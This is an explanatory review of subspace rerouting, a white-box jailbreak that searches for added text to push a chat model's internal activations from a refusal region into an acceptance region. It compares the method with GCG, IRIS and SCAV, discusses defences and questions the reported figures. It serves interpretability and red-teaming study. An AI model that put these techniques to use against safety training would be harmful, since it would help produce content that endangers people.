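# Jailbreaking open models by targeting their internal acceptance subspaces

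## How a model's refusal shows up in its internal activations

Subspace rerouting (SSR) is a method for jailbreaking language models, which means getting a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) claim that a chat model's internal state falls into one region for requests it refuses and another for requests it accepts. They also claim that an automatic search can find text that, when added to a harmful request, moves the internal state from the refusal region to the acceptance region. They report success rates of 80–95% on small open models.

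A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (16 in Llama 3.2 1b, the smallest model in the paper). Each layer adds to the vector an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network that processes each position separately. The resulting vector at a given layer is the token's activation. Attention can't bring in information from later tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. The model uses that activation to compute the first token of its reply.

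After pretraining, a model will continue any kind of text. Developers then fine-tune it to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, but their methods differ. Meta trained the 1b and 3b versions of Llama 3.2 partly on pairs of better and worse answers, Google relied on filtering the training data for Gemma 2 2b, and Alibaba used supervised examples for Qwen 2.5 1.5b. All four are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model and record all its activations. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack, and someone who sees only a model's replies over the internet cannot run one on that model.

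### Locating the boundary

Winninger and colleagues needed two sets of requests that differed in harmfulness and as little else as possible. They took 60 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used 2023 collection, and changed a few words in each to make a harmless version. For instance, a request for a plan to hack a government database became a request for a plan to secure one. Earlier studies had mostly compared AdvBench with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Those two collections also differ in topic and sentence structure, so a classifier could tell them apart without detecting harmfulness.

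Pairing harmful and harmless prompts does not correct an imbalance in the source dataset. By the paper's count, 46% of AdvBench concerns cybersecurity, and many of its entries are near-duplicates. The paper's own dataset was built with this in mind, but the results derived from it still leaned towards hacking and Python scripting. In some attacks using requests about bombs, the model wrote a Python class named "Bomb". The boundary derived from these data therefore partly separates malicious computing tasks from benign ones.

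With the 120 sentences in hand, they recorded the last token's activation at each layer and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a very simple classifier:

p = sigmoid(W·e + b)

Here e is the activation, W is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset called the bias. The sigmoid maps the result to between 0 and 1. The points where W·e + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two classes. On Llama 3.2 1b, the probes reached 79% accuracy at layer 1, 86% at layer 2 and 95% at layer 3. From layer 5 onwards, accuracy was at least 97%.

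These accuracies were probably measured on the training sentences. Winninger and colleagues mention no held-out set, and their figures fit a training set of 102 sentences. They list an accuracy of 99.0% for five layers, which means one error among 96 to 105 sentences, and only 102 in that range also fits all their other accuracies. That is 85% of the 120 sentences, an ordinary share to train on. If the 102 were the test set, only 18 sentences would be left for training.

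Training accuracy is a weak test here because an activation in Llama 3.2 1b has 2,048 entries, and with that many weights a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 102 points, including a random one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides better evidence from a similar probe, cross-validated on Qwen 2.5 1.5b, one of the same four models. On prompts outside its training data, that probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. So the separation is real, at least for AdvBench against Alpaca, the easier comparison. But a boundary learned from AdvBench carries over much less well to unsafe prompts with different phrasing, which the probe gave an average harm score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench prompts.

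### The refusal direction

There is a second way to draw the boundary, and it needs no training. At a given layer, average the activations for the harmful requests (μ₊), average those for the harmless ones (μ₋), subtract, and scale the result to length one:

r̂ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The dot product r̂·e measures how far an activation e lies along the refusal direction r̂. Winninger and colleagues define the acceptance subspace as the set of activations for which this product is negative.

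Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and its activations average (1.5, 2) on harmful requests and (−1.5, −2) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new activation at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and falls on the refusal side. One at (−1, −0.5) scores −1.0 and falls on the acceptance side.

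The acceptance subspace is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The word "subspace" is used loosely here, because a mathematical subspace contains every multiple of each of its points. Multiplying (−1, −0.5) by −1 gives (1, 0.5), which scores +1.0 and is on the refusal side.

Putting that boundary at zero is also an assumption. It works in the toy case because the two averages sit symmetrically around the origin. Shift both by (5, 0) and the direction stays the same, but the harmful average now scores 5.5 and the harmless average 0.5, so a cut at zero would put typical harmless requests on the refusal side. The right cut would be at 3. A trained probe can make this correction through its bias, and a zero threshold agrees with the probe only if that bias is close to zero. Winninger and colleagues report that it is, and that the probe's weights line up with the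 refusal direction, so the two methods draw nearly the same boundary. (A bias usually starts near zero in training, so a small final value is only modest evidence that the data centre there.)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) named the direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a separate validation set. They then subtracted the component along that direction from every activation while the model ran. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but after this change they stopped refusing and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the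 health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the effect of text alone. In one small Qwen model, adding a meaningless-looking string to the end of harmful requests lowered their scores along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones, while random strings of the same length left the scores high. This result comes from one string on one model, but it shows that a user can change, through the prompt alone, the same quantity that Arditi and colleagues had edited directly. Subspace rerouting exploits this possibility.

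Winninger and colleagues computed a separate direction at every layer and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In all four models, the directions from later layers are nearly identical, with similarities approaching 1. Probes trained on one late layer also classify activations from other late layers well. The pattern begins about two-thirds of the way through the model, and they suggest it may be a fundamental property of aligned models. But part of the similarity arises because each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, and because the same 60 pairs are used to compute the direction at every layer. Whatever its cause, the stability helps the search for inputs, since an activation that crosses the boundary late in the model meets much the same boundary at the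 next layer.

### Harmfulness or refusal?

Both methods use sentences sorted by whether they are "harmful" or "harmless", not by whether the model refused them. For the Llama and Gemma models, sorting by refusal would probably produce almost the same groups, because these models refused all the unmodified harmful requests in the paper's tests. If a model refuses every harmful sentence and answers every harmless one, a probe trained on those sentences could be detecting either harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that their own direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

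Winninger and colleagues have evidence that the direction represents refusal. They passed it through the matrix that Llama 3.2 1b uses to turn its final activation into a choice of token. In the later layers, the top tokens included "cannot", "refused" and "I", the word this model uses to begin its refusals. They also got the model to engage with a request it normally declines by editing its activations along the direction as it ran.

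Where they took their readings may explain this. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Winninger and colleagues labelled requests by harm but took their readings at the end of the prompt, a position that reflects refusal more than harm.

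To check that the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the only answers. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". In the discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" is hardly a refusal. The researchers conceded that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

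Work from 2026 suggests that the harm and refusal directions differ, but by an amount that varies across models and layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two positions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions are close together in the middle layers and separate in the late layers. On Qwen 2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studies a multilingual model, reports a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal.

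Chua and colleagues also measured the harm and refusal signals for three families of successful jailbreak prompts. Prompts that give the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while requests disguised as code lowered both. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, yet the model still answered. This last result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the side of a refusal boundary that the activations fall on determines what the model does.

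Kwon tried to study refusal while holding harm constant, using a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone. With a weakened prefill, Qwen 2.5 1.5b refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and complied with 29. The difference in means between those two groups had a cosine of 0.06 with the harm direction, so the two directions were almost unrelated. The new direction ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the best such direction at any layer reached 73%. Adding the new direction back during a full-strength attack restored no refusals. Kwon concludes that no single direction controls refusal in the Qwen models, though in SmolLM2, another small model, one direction predicted the decision about as well as a full probe.

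The 0.06 may partly reflect noise, because seventy prompts are few for estimating a direction in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, and a noisy estimate will look unrelated to almost any other direction. Kwon's main evidence that the decision spreads over several directions is that a full linear probe predicted it at about 85%, but the steering failure is stronger evidence. A linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, the one its weights define, so the probe result may mean only that the difference in means missed a better direction.

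A low cosine also does not mean that refusal is unrelated to harm. Kwon had drawn roughly that conclusion from an earlier low figure, but retracted it because harmless prompts with frightening vocabulary had distorted the measurement. When Kwon tested vocabulary and harm separately, refusal tracked harm, and Qwen 2.5 1.5b refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words.

The cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction can depend heavily on how the two are constructed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal signal further downstream, but 0.977 with a refusal direction built at the same token from an overlapping set of prompts. Subspace rerouting is the extreme form of the second case. The subspace rerouting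 paper uses one set of harm-labelled pairs and one token position, so the harm and refusal directions are the same vector by construction, and the paper's data cannot distinguish them.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering the model along any of them increased refusals in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless prompts. When they removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Because AdvBench requests trigger safety refusals, a boundary drawn from harm labels can be a usable target for an attacker making those requests,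 even if it captures only part of how a model decides to refuse.

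## How subspace rerouting changes an input's internal representation

To exploit the boundary between refusal and acceptance, an attacker needs text that moves a request across it. Subspace rerouting searches for such text by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023. Both methods add tokens to a harmful request and look for changes that improve a numerical score, but the score measures something different in each. They guide the search with gradients, which estimate how small changes in the input affect the score.

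GCG optimizes text to make the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is". The attacker hopes that a model that starts to comply will continue, and early chat models often did. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests this happened because safety fine-tuning mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that got past them had little ability to switch to refusing.

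Newer models give the agreeable opening that GCG targets but then fail to provide what was requested. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four Llama and Gemma models and labelled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and almost always gave an incomplete or irrelevant answer. Attacks with better GCG scores led to fewer outright refusals but hardly any more successes. The success rate was not much higher even when Zhu and colleagues wrote the agreeable opening into the reply themselves, which satisfies GCG's objective perfectly. Winninger and colleagues show a Gemma 2 2b reply that promises a tutorial in its first line and declines to give one in its second.

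SSR's score is the sum of the distances between the last token's activation and the acceptance region at one or more chosen layers. Because the score doesn't depend on the reply, the model can comply in any words. The search also saves time because it never has to run the model beyond the deepest chosen layer.

### Three targets

Winninger and colleagues built three variants. Probe-SSR uses the trained linear probes, and rewards text that raises their estimate that the request is harmless.

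Steering-SSR uses the refusal direction. It is named after activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. It searches for text that has the same effect as such an edit. If a harmful request scores 2 along the refusal direction and the edit would bring the score to −2, the search favours text that brings it close to −2. The original formula also favoured text that left the rest of the activation unchanged, but this made little difference.

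Without that extra term, the two variants are nearly the same in theory, because the probes and the refusal direction give almost the same boundary. Yet Probe-SSR did much better on three of the four models. Winninger and colleagues suspect they chose a poor formula for Steering-SSR. It might matter that Steering-SSR penalises text for overshooting its target value, while Probe-SSR never penalises an activation for going deeper into the acceptance region.

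Attention-SSR instead targets attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head weights earlier tokens in its own way. Winninger and colleagues saw certain heads put most of their weight on the harmful words of the request in failed jailbreaks, but on the added text in successful ones. They tried rewarding text for drawing these heads' attention, and then for shrinking the heads' output. The second approach worked slightly better, but neither worked well. The variant looked successful on Qwen 2.5 1.5b, but targeting random heads in the late layers did about as well. It was also unclear which heads to target, because three methods for finding safety-relevant heads identified different ones. Switching off a single head did not make any of the tested models comply, so there was no easy way to tell which method was right.

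There is better evidence that attention matters, though it comes from GCG rather than SSR. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2b and blocked attention from the added text to the formatting tokens just before the reply. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from successful prompts into failed ones made most of the failed prompts work. Successful GCG text contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last token's attention output as other kinds of added text, and the harmful request's contribution shrank sharply. SSR also takes its readings at the last formatting token, so these results support that choice of position.

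However, capturing attention does not guarantee a jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the strength of the capture varied widely among prompts that the model refused. Across different pieces of added text, capture strength correlated moderately (0.55) with the share of harmful requests that the text got the model to answer. Rewarding attention capture did help when they added that reward to GCG's usual objective. Attention-SSR rewarded only attention capture, which may be part of the reason it did so badly.

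Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence. While the model ran, they scaled down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens by a factor of ten. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2b, 16% on Qwen 2.5 1.5b and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks dropped by about two percentage points or less. The starting rate was 60% on all three models, presumably because of how they assembled the test prompts, so it is a poor measure of how vulnerable each model is. They did not test the defence against SSR or any attack designed to get around it.

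### How many layers the search must target

Moving the activation across the boundary at one layer may not be enough. Winninger and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1b with Probe-SSR and very short added text. Every attempt that targeted a single early layer failed. The activation crossed to the harmless side at that layer, but the probes at the following layers soon classified it as harmful again, and the model refused.

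With a second target near the end of the model, 54% of attempts succeeded. In the successful attempts, the probes' estimate that the request was harmless stayed around 0.6 through the middle layers and rose towards the end, while in the failures it dropped sharply in the middle. With three targets spread through the model, every attempt succeeded, and the estimate stayed close to 1 from the first target onwards.

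Winninger and colleagues think the model recovers from an early shift because its representation of harm has not yet stabilized. A simpler possibility is that later layers attend to the harmful words again and rebuild the harm signal unless the added text keeps interfering. They can do this because attention cannot carry information from later tokens to earlier ones, so text added after a request leaves the activations of the request's own tokens unchanged.

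The experiment changed both the number of targets and their position. Winninger and colleagues report no run with a single late target, so the improvement from 0% to 54% might come from having a late target rather than having two. They also don't give the number of attempts, and say they compared too few strategies to draw a conclusion.

Later work on Llama 2 7b gives mixed support to the idea that targeting more layers works better. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for text that lowers the refusal signal at different sets of layers and token positions. Targeting every layer and position removed refusal phrases from 91% of replies, compared with 84% for one layer and one position. But targeting every layer at one position, the closest setup to SSR, did so in only 76%. They used the same direction at every layer, while SSR computes a new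 one for each, and this may have weakened the result.

### The comparison with activation steering

Winninger and colleagues compared how SSR and direct steering change activations in Llama 3.2 1b. They ran 60 harmful sentences unmodified, with random text added, with SSR text added, and with direct steering at the layers SSR had targeted. Steering moved the activations away from the refusal direction at each edit, but they drifted back towards it in the layers between. With SSR text, the activations stayed on the acceptance side throughout, even at layers the search had not targeted.

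The comparison between steering and SSR was uneven in two ways. Steering with a coefficient a multiplies an activation's component along the refusal direction by 1 + a. The steering runs used −2, which reverses the component's sign. The SSR search used −3, which reverses the sign and doubles the size, so its target was twice as far past zero. The SSR runs also used only text that had already produced a jailbreak. Text whose effect faded in later layers would probably have failed, as it did in the depth experiment, and been excluded. Some of the stability therefore comes from this selection.

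Winninger and colleagues suggest that steered activations drift back toward refusal because no input could produce them and later layers correct them. As evidence, they found that steered activations had a different overall distribution from those of the unmodified prompts, while SSR text changed the distribution about as little as random text did. But the steered activations remained distinct all the way through the model, so any correction by later layers restored the refusal signal without making the activations normal.

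Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a version of the claim that no input could produce these states. A model can receive only countably many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely (with probability 1) gives a point that no prompt produces. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors, such as the refusal direction. Even if someone picks a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

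Mishra and colleagues also ran tests on three small models, including Llama 3.2 1b. An algorithm that recovers prompts from ordinary activations failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead picked the nearest available token at each position, they mostly got the original harmful prompt back, and the model responded to it as it normally would. They then tried placing examples of compliance before the request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than before.

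The proof concerns exact matches between prompts and steered states, which SSR does not need. SSR only needs an activation on the right side of a boundary, and infinitely many points there could work. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state. The lack of an exact match also does not explain the drift, because even an edit too small to affect the model's behaviour would almost surely produce a state that no prompt matches exactly.

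The depth experiment is stronger evidence against the explanation. When SSR targeted a single early layer, real text produced the shifted activation, but the later layers still reversed the shift. So an activation can drift back even if an input can produce it. The difference between steering and successful SSR text may simply be that the text stays in the prompt and can affect every layer, while a steering edit acts only at the layers where it is applied.

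Language models can also recover from steering while they write. This is separate from the drift in Winninger and colleagues' experiment, which happens between layers, before the model has written anything. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics and counted how often they interrupted themselves and then gave a better answer. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of replies, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. The interruptions were largely a reaction to the off-topic text already written, since an unsteered model given a similar opening corrected itself more often.

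### When activations cross the boundary but the jailbreak fails

The acceptance region is a proxy for what an attacker wants, and that proxy had failed in an earlier course project that Winninger published under a pen name. *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks* (Le magicien quantique, 2024) targeted the refusal direction at one layer of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The search lowered the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt's activation and the refusal direction from 0.48 to almost zero, and at best to −0.05, but the model still refused every time.

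The project's conclusion that evading the refusal region is not sufficient for a jailbreak may be too strong, because a similarity of −0.05 is barely below zero, and zero may not be where this model's boundary lies. The project also targeted only one layer, the approach that later failed on Llama 3.2 1b. According to the write-up, almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity near zero is weak evidence of a meaningful change.

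Even when SSR worked, its score was only a rough guide to which texts would work best. In one 16-second run on Llama 3.2 1b, with a single harmful request, Winninger and colleagues kept 160 candidate texts and tested them all, and 92 produced a jailbreak. The candidate with the best SSR score was not among them, and the most harmful reply came from one with a noticeably worse score. The score helped the search find texts that often worked, but it could not identify the most effective one, so an attacker still has to generate several candidates and read the replies, much as with GCG.

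Cakar and colleagues found a wider gap between lowering the refusal signal and getting harmful content. Their activation-based searches left 76–91% of replies without refusal phrases, but two classifiers flagged only 0–9% of the replies as harmful. Even with no attack, 39% of replies contained none of the listed phrases, so their absence is a lenient test. When they removed the refusal direction directly from the activations, the classifiers flagged 54% and 62% of replies. The direction clearly affected the model's replies, but lowering it through text did not have the same effect. Their searches were short and had to find one text for many requests, which is harder than tailoring the text to each request, as SSR does.

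SSR also controls the activations only up to the start of the reply. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply in their successful jailbreaks. With persona prompts and reworded requests, both signals were strong by then, even where they had been low at the end of the prompt, but they returned too late to stop the model. Chua and colleagues did not test GCG or SSR, but their results show that a signal that is low before the reply can rise during it.

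Added text can also change what the user is asking, which is a more basic problem. Winninger and colleagues report that this was common when the text came before the request or was nearly as long as the request. Llama answered almost all of their bomb-making requests with recipes for cakes that offered an "explosion" of flavours. In another case, the added words turned a request about mail fraud into a question about email server performance.

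When the added text was five tokens long, about 30% of the results were readable, and many asked for a lawful or responsible version of the task or set it in a simulation. A request with such a phrase attached may be less harmful, and a good classifier should move it towards the harmless side, so the probe may be correct in these cases. The search's score improves whether the added text disguises a harmful request or replaces it with a harmless one, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

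### Running the search in reverse

Researchers can also use the same search to find out what a direction responds to. Winninger and colleagues left a blank at the end of "How to create a" and searched for words that would push the activation of Llama 3.2 1b towards the refusal direction instead of away from it. One run produced words such as "malware", "scam" and "hostage", and another produced slurs. They call this a reverse lens because it finds input words that activate the direction, rather than output words, such as "cannot", that the direction promotes.

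About one run in three gave a clear result, each within seconds. The words within a run are variations on one another, so a list of ten similar words counts as one finding. Another test applied the method to GPT-2 small, an older model, using an internal feature that earlier research had linked to firearms. About one run in five returned words like "handguns" and "weapon", while the unsuccessful runs typically never activated the feature.

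## Success rates and speed compared with other gradient-based attacks

Winninger and colleagues tested all three variants of SSR on harmful requests from AdvBench. For comparison, they ran the same kind of requests with no added text and with nanoGCG, a public implementation of GCG that includes several later improvements. The table lists each attack's success rate in percent.

| Model | Probe-SSR | Steering-SSR | Attention-SSR | nanoGCG | No attack |
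|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5b | 91 | 95 | 94 | 85 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1b | 88 | 53 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3b | 80 | 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2b | 84 | 54 | 34 | 53 | 0 |

Probe-SSR beat nanoGCG on every model, by about 80 points on the two Llama models, 31 on Gemma and 6 on Qwen.

The headline success rates of 80–95% are for the best variant on each model. Probe-SSR alone scored 80–91%, and Steering-SSR scored only 40–54% outside Qwen. The 95% comes from Steering-SSR on Qwen 2.5 1.5b. That model is a poor test of any attack because it answered 12% of the harmful requests without any added text, and nanoGCG reached 85% on it. Winninger and colleagues concluded that any added text may jailbreak it. On the other three models, the best variant succeeded 80–88% of the time.

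### What counted as a success

Winninger and colleagues first discarded replies that contained stock refusal phrases. A language model then scored the rest for harmful content, and the researchers checked ambiguous cases by hand. Many earlier studies used a looser test, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The researchers also considered using a safety classifier, but it wrongly flagged a "bank hacking" script that consisted of placeholder comments and passed a reply that set out a plan for infiltrating a government agency.

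The paper doesn't give the number of requests behind the SSR figures, so their precision is hard to judge. With 50 requests, for example, an observed rate of 80% would be consistent with a true rate from about 67% to 89%. It also doesn't specify whether the test requests overlapped with the 60 AdvBench requests used to draw the boundary. An overlap would favour SSR, because the probes would have been trained on requests used to test the attack.

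It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. A single SSR run can produce many candidate texts, as the 16-second run described earlier did. If a run counted as successful whenever any candidate worked, the reported rates would be higher than for someone who tries only the best-scoring candidate.

### The nanoGCG baseline

The nanoGCG success rates are not all counted the same way. Gemma's 53% is the share of requests that nanoGCG jailbroke within ten attempts, but only 44 of 218 individual attempts (20%) succeeded. Llama 3.2 1b's 6% is close to its rate for individual attempts (13 of 245), while Qwen's 85% falls between its rates for one attempt (82%) and ten (89%). If Probe-SSR's 84% on Gemma comes from single attempts, as the paper's labelling implies, its lead over nanoGCG's single-attempt rate is 64 points rather than 31.

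On Gemma, nanoGCG succeeded in 20% of single attempts and jailbroke 53% of requests within ten attempts. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. The gap suggests that nanoGCG jailbroke some requests repeatedly and others rarely or never.

The 0% success rate on Llama 3.2 3b comes from 24 attempts of about two hours each. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%, which is still far below Probe-SSR's 80%.

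Other researchers have found GCG similarly weak on these model families. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2% success rate on Llama 3 8B, and *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports 5% on Llama 3.1 8B after a short search. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 3 of 22 requests (14%) on Gemma 2 2b. These rates are close to nanoGCG's 5% on Llama 3.2 1b and 20% on Gemma, so a faulty baseline probably doesn't explain SSR's lead.

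However, running a new search for every request may not be the best way to use GCG. Huang and colleagues generated 50 GCG texts, each for a different request, and then tried every text on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, 34% of the texts worked on the request they were made for, while the best text worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. The best text was chosen using the same 50 requests, so its figures are somewhat inflated, but the results suggest that GCG's search is noisy and that an attacker can gain a lot by reusing its best result. Winninger and colleagues report no such test for nanoGCG or SSR.

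### How much faster SSR is

The SSR paper gives two inconsistent sets of running times for nanoGCG. One is 35 minutes per attempt for Qwen, 94 for Llama 3.2 1b and 54 for Gemma. The other is the time to generate one jailbreak, given as 2,181, 5,610 and 3,347 respectively, also labelled as minutes.

The second list is almost certainly labelled with the wrong unit. If its figures are in seconds, they come to 36, 94 and 56 minutes, almost the same as the first list. Failed attempts don't explain the difference, because dividing the time per attempt by the success rate gives about 43, 1,770 and 270 minutes per jailbreak, which doesn't match the second list. Taken literally, the label would make Probe-SSR nearly 19,000 times faster than nanoGCG on Llama 3.2 1b, when the ratio is about 310.

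| Model | Probe-SSR (minutes) | nanoGCG, one attempt (minutes) | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5b | 0.1 | 36 | 360 |
| Llama 3.2 1b | 0.3 | 94 | 310 |
| Llama 3.2 3b | 1 | 117 | 120 |
| Gemma 2 2b | 4 | 56 | 14 |

These ratios are rough. Qwen's 0.1 minutes is rounded, so its speedup could be from about 240 to 730 times. The ratios also don't account for how often each attack fails. On Llama 3.2 1b, nanoGCG needed about 30 hours of computing for each successful jailbreak, while Probe-SSR needed well under a minute, which makes SSR thousands of times faster per success.

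Training the probes took about 15 minutes on average. Including that time cuts the speedup for a single request to about six times on Llama 3.2 1b, three times on Gemma and two and a half times on Qwen. Spread over 100 requests, the training adds only nine seconds to each. The reported times also exclude choosing settings, and Winninger and colleagues say the number of settings makes the attack hard to perform.

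Faster steps explain only a small part of SSR's speedup. Even for the attacks that needed just a third of the model, stopping at the deepest targeted layer would make each step only about three times faster. On Llama 3.2 3b, *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) used a probe to score candidates in AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts through repeated mutation and selection. Success rates stayed the same or rose, while search time fell by about half. SSR's much larger speedup probably comes from examining far fewer candidates.

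### Model size and transfer

All four models in the SSR experiments date from 2024 and have 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well SSR works on larger or newer models.

SSR text made for one model also rarely worked on another. Winninger and colleagues tested all 12 pairings of source and target model. The transfer rate averaged 7% and was zero for six of the pairings. The highest rate was 33%, for text made on Llama 3.2 1b and used on Qwen, which already answered 12% of requests with no attack. On Qwen, text from Llama 3.2 3b reached 13% and text from Gemma 6%, so neither did clearly better than no attack. Between the two Llama models, transfer was 16% from the smaller to the larger and zero in the other direction. The researchers call these rates extremely poor and attribute them to how precisely SSR targets one model's internals.

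### Earlier attacks on the same signal

Before SSR, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCAV in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. Like SSR, its text version searches for text that crosses the boundary of a linear probe for harmful requests, but it evolves prompts in the same way as AutoDAN instead of using gradients. On 50 AdvBench requests, SCAV got useful harmful answers from Llama 2 7b 44% of the time, compared with 10% for GCG. The paper's better-known average of 99% comes from editing activations directly, and it counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

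SCAV did much worse on a newer model, Llama 3, where Huang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 4% of requests. Their method, IRIS, reached 58% on the same 50 requests with the same judge. Like GCG, IRIS uses gradient search to make the model give a chosen reply, but it adds a penalty for activity along the refusal direction. Its target reply is the answer the model gives when researchers remove that direction from its activations, rather than the usual "Sure, here is."

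Most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty, because IRIS still reached 50% with the standard opening. But IRIS did best when it combined the penalty with the reply goal. SSR uses only an internal target, so a reply goal might improve it too. IRIS's 58% isn't directly comparable with Probe-SSR's 80–88%, because the IRIS test used a larger model and a different judge.

IRIS text also transferred far better than SSR text. IRIS text made on Llama 3 worked on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 90% of requests to each of two Mistral models. The choice of targets explains some of this success, since plain GCG text from Llama 3 worked 44% of the time on one of the Mistral models, and IRIS text worked only 8% of the time on Llama 2.

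Huang and colleagues then tested the best text from 50 searches on closed models. It succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4o and 86% of requests to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A version of the attack that started from a hand-written prompt reached 76% on GPT-4o, but AutoDAN, which starts the same way and has no refusal penalty, reached 56%. Human prompt writing therefore accounts for much of the highest transfer rates, but an attack that targets the refusal direction can still transfer well.

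### Later tests of refusal-direction targets

Cakar and colleagues found less evidence that an internal target beats GCG. In their tests on Llama 2 7b, GCG and the objective closest to SSR each removed refusal phrases from 76% of replies, and neither classifier flagged any reply from either attack as harmful. Their other objectives removed refusal phrases more often, but the classifiers still flagged few of the replies.

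The ranking of their objectives is also unstable. *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), an earlier course paper by the same researchers, reported scores of 82% for targeting a single layer and position and 75% for targeting everything. In the 2026 version, targeting a single layer and position scored 84% and targeting everything scored 91%. The researchers had changed the prompts they used for the search, and each score comes from one piece of text, so chance could account for much of the reversal.

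The 2026 paper also reports that Soft-GCG, a separate method, is 33 times faster than GCG, taking about 2.5 minutes instead of 81. Soft-GCG searches over blends of tokens and gradually converges on real ones. Like GCG, it optimizes for a chosen reply, so the speedup is not evidence that targeting the refusal direction helps.

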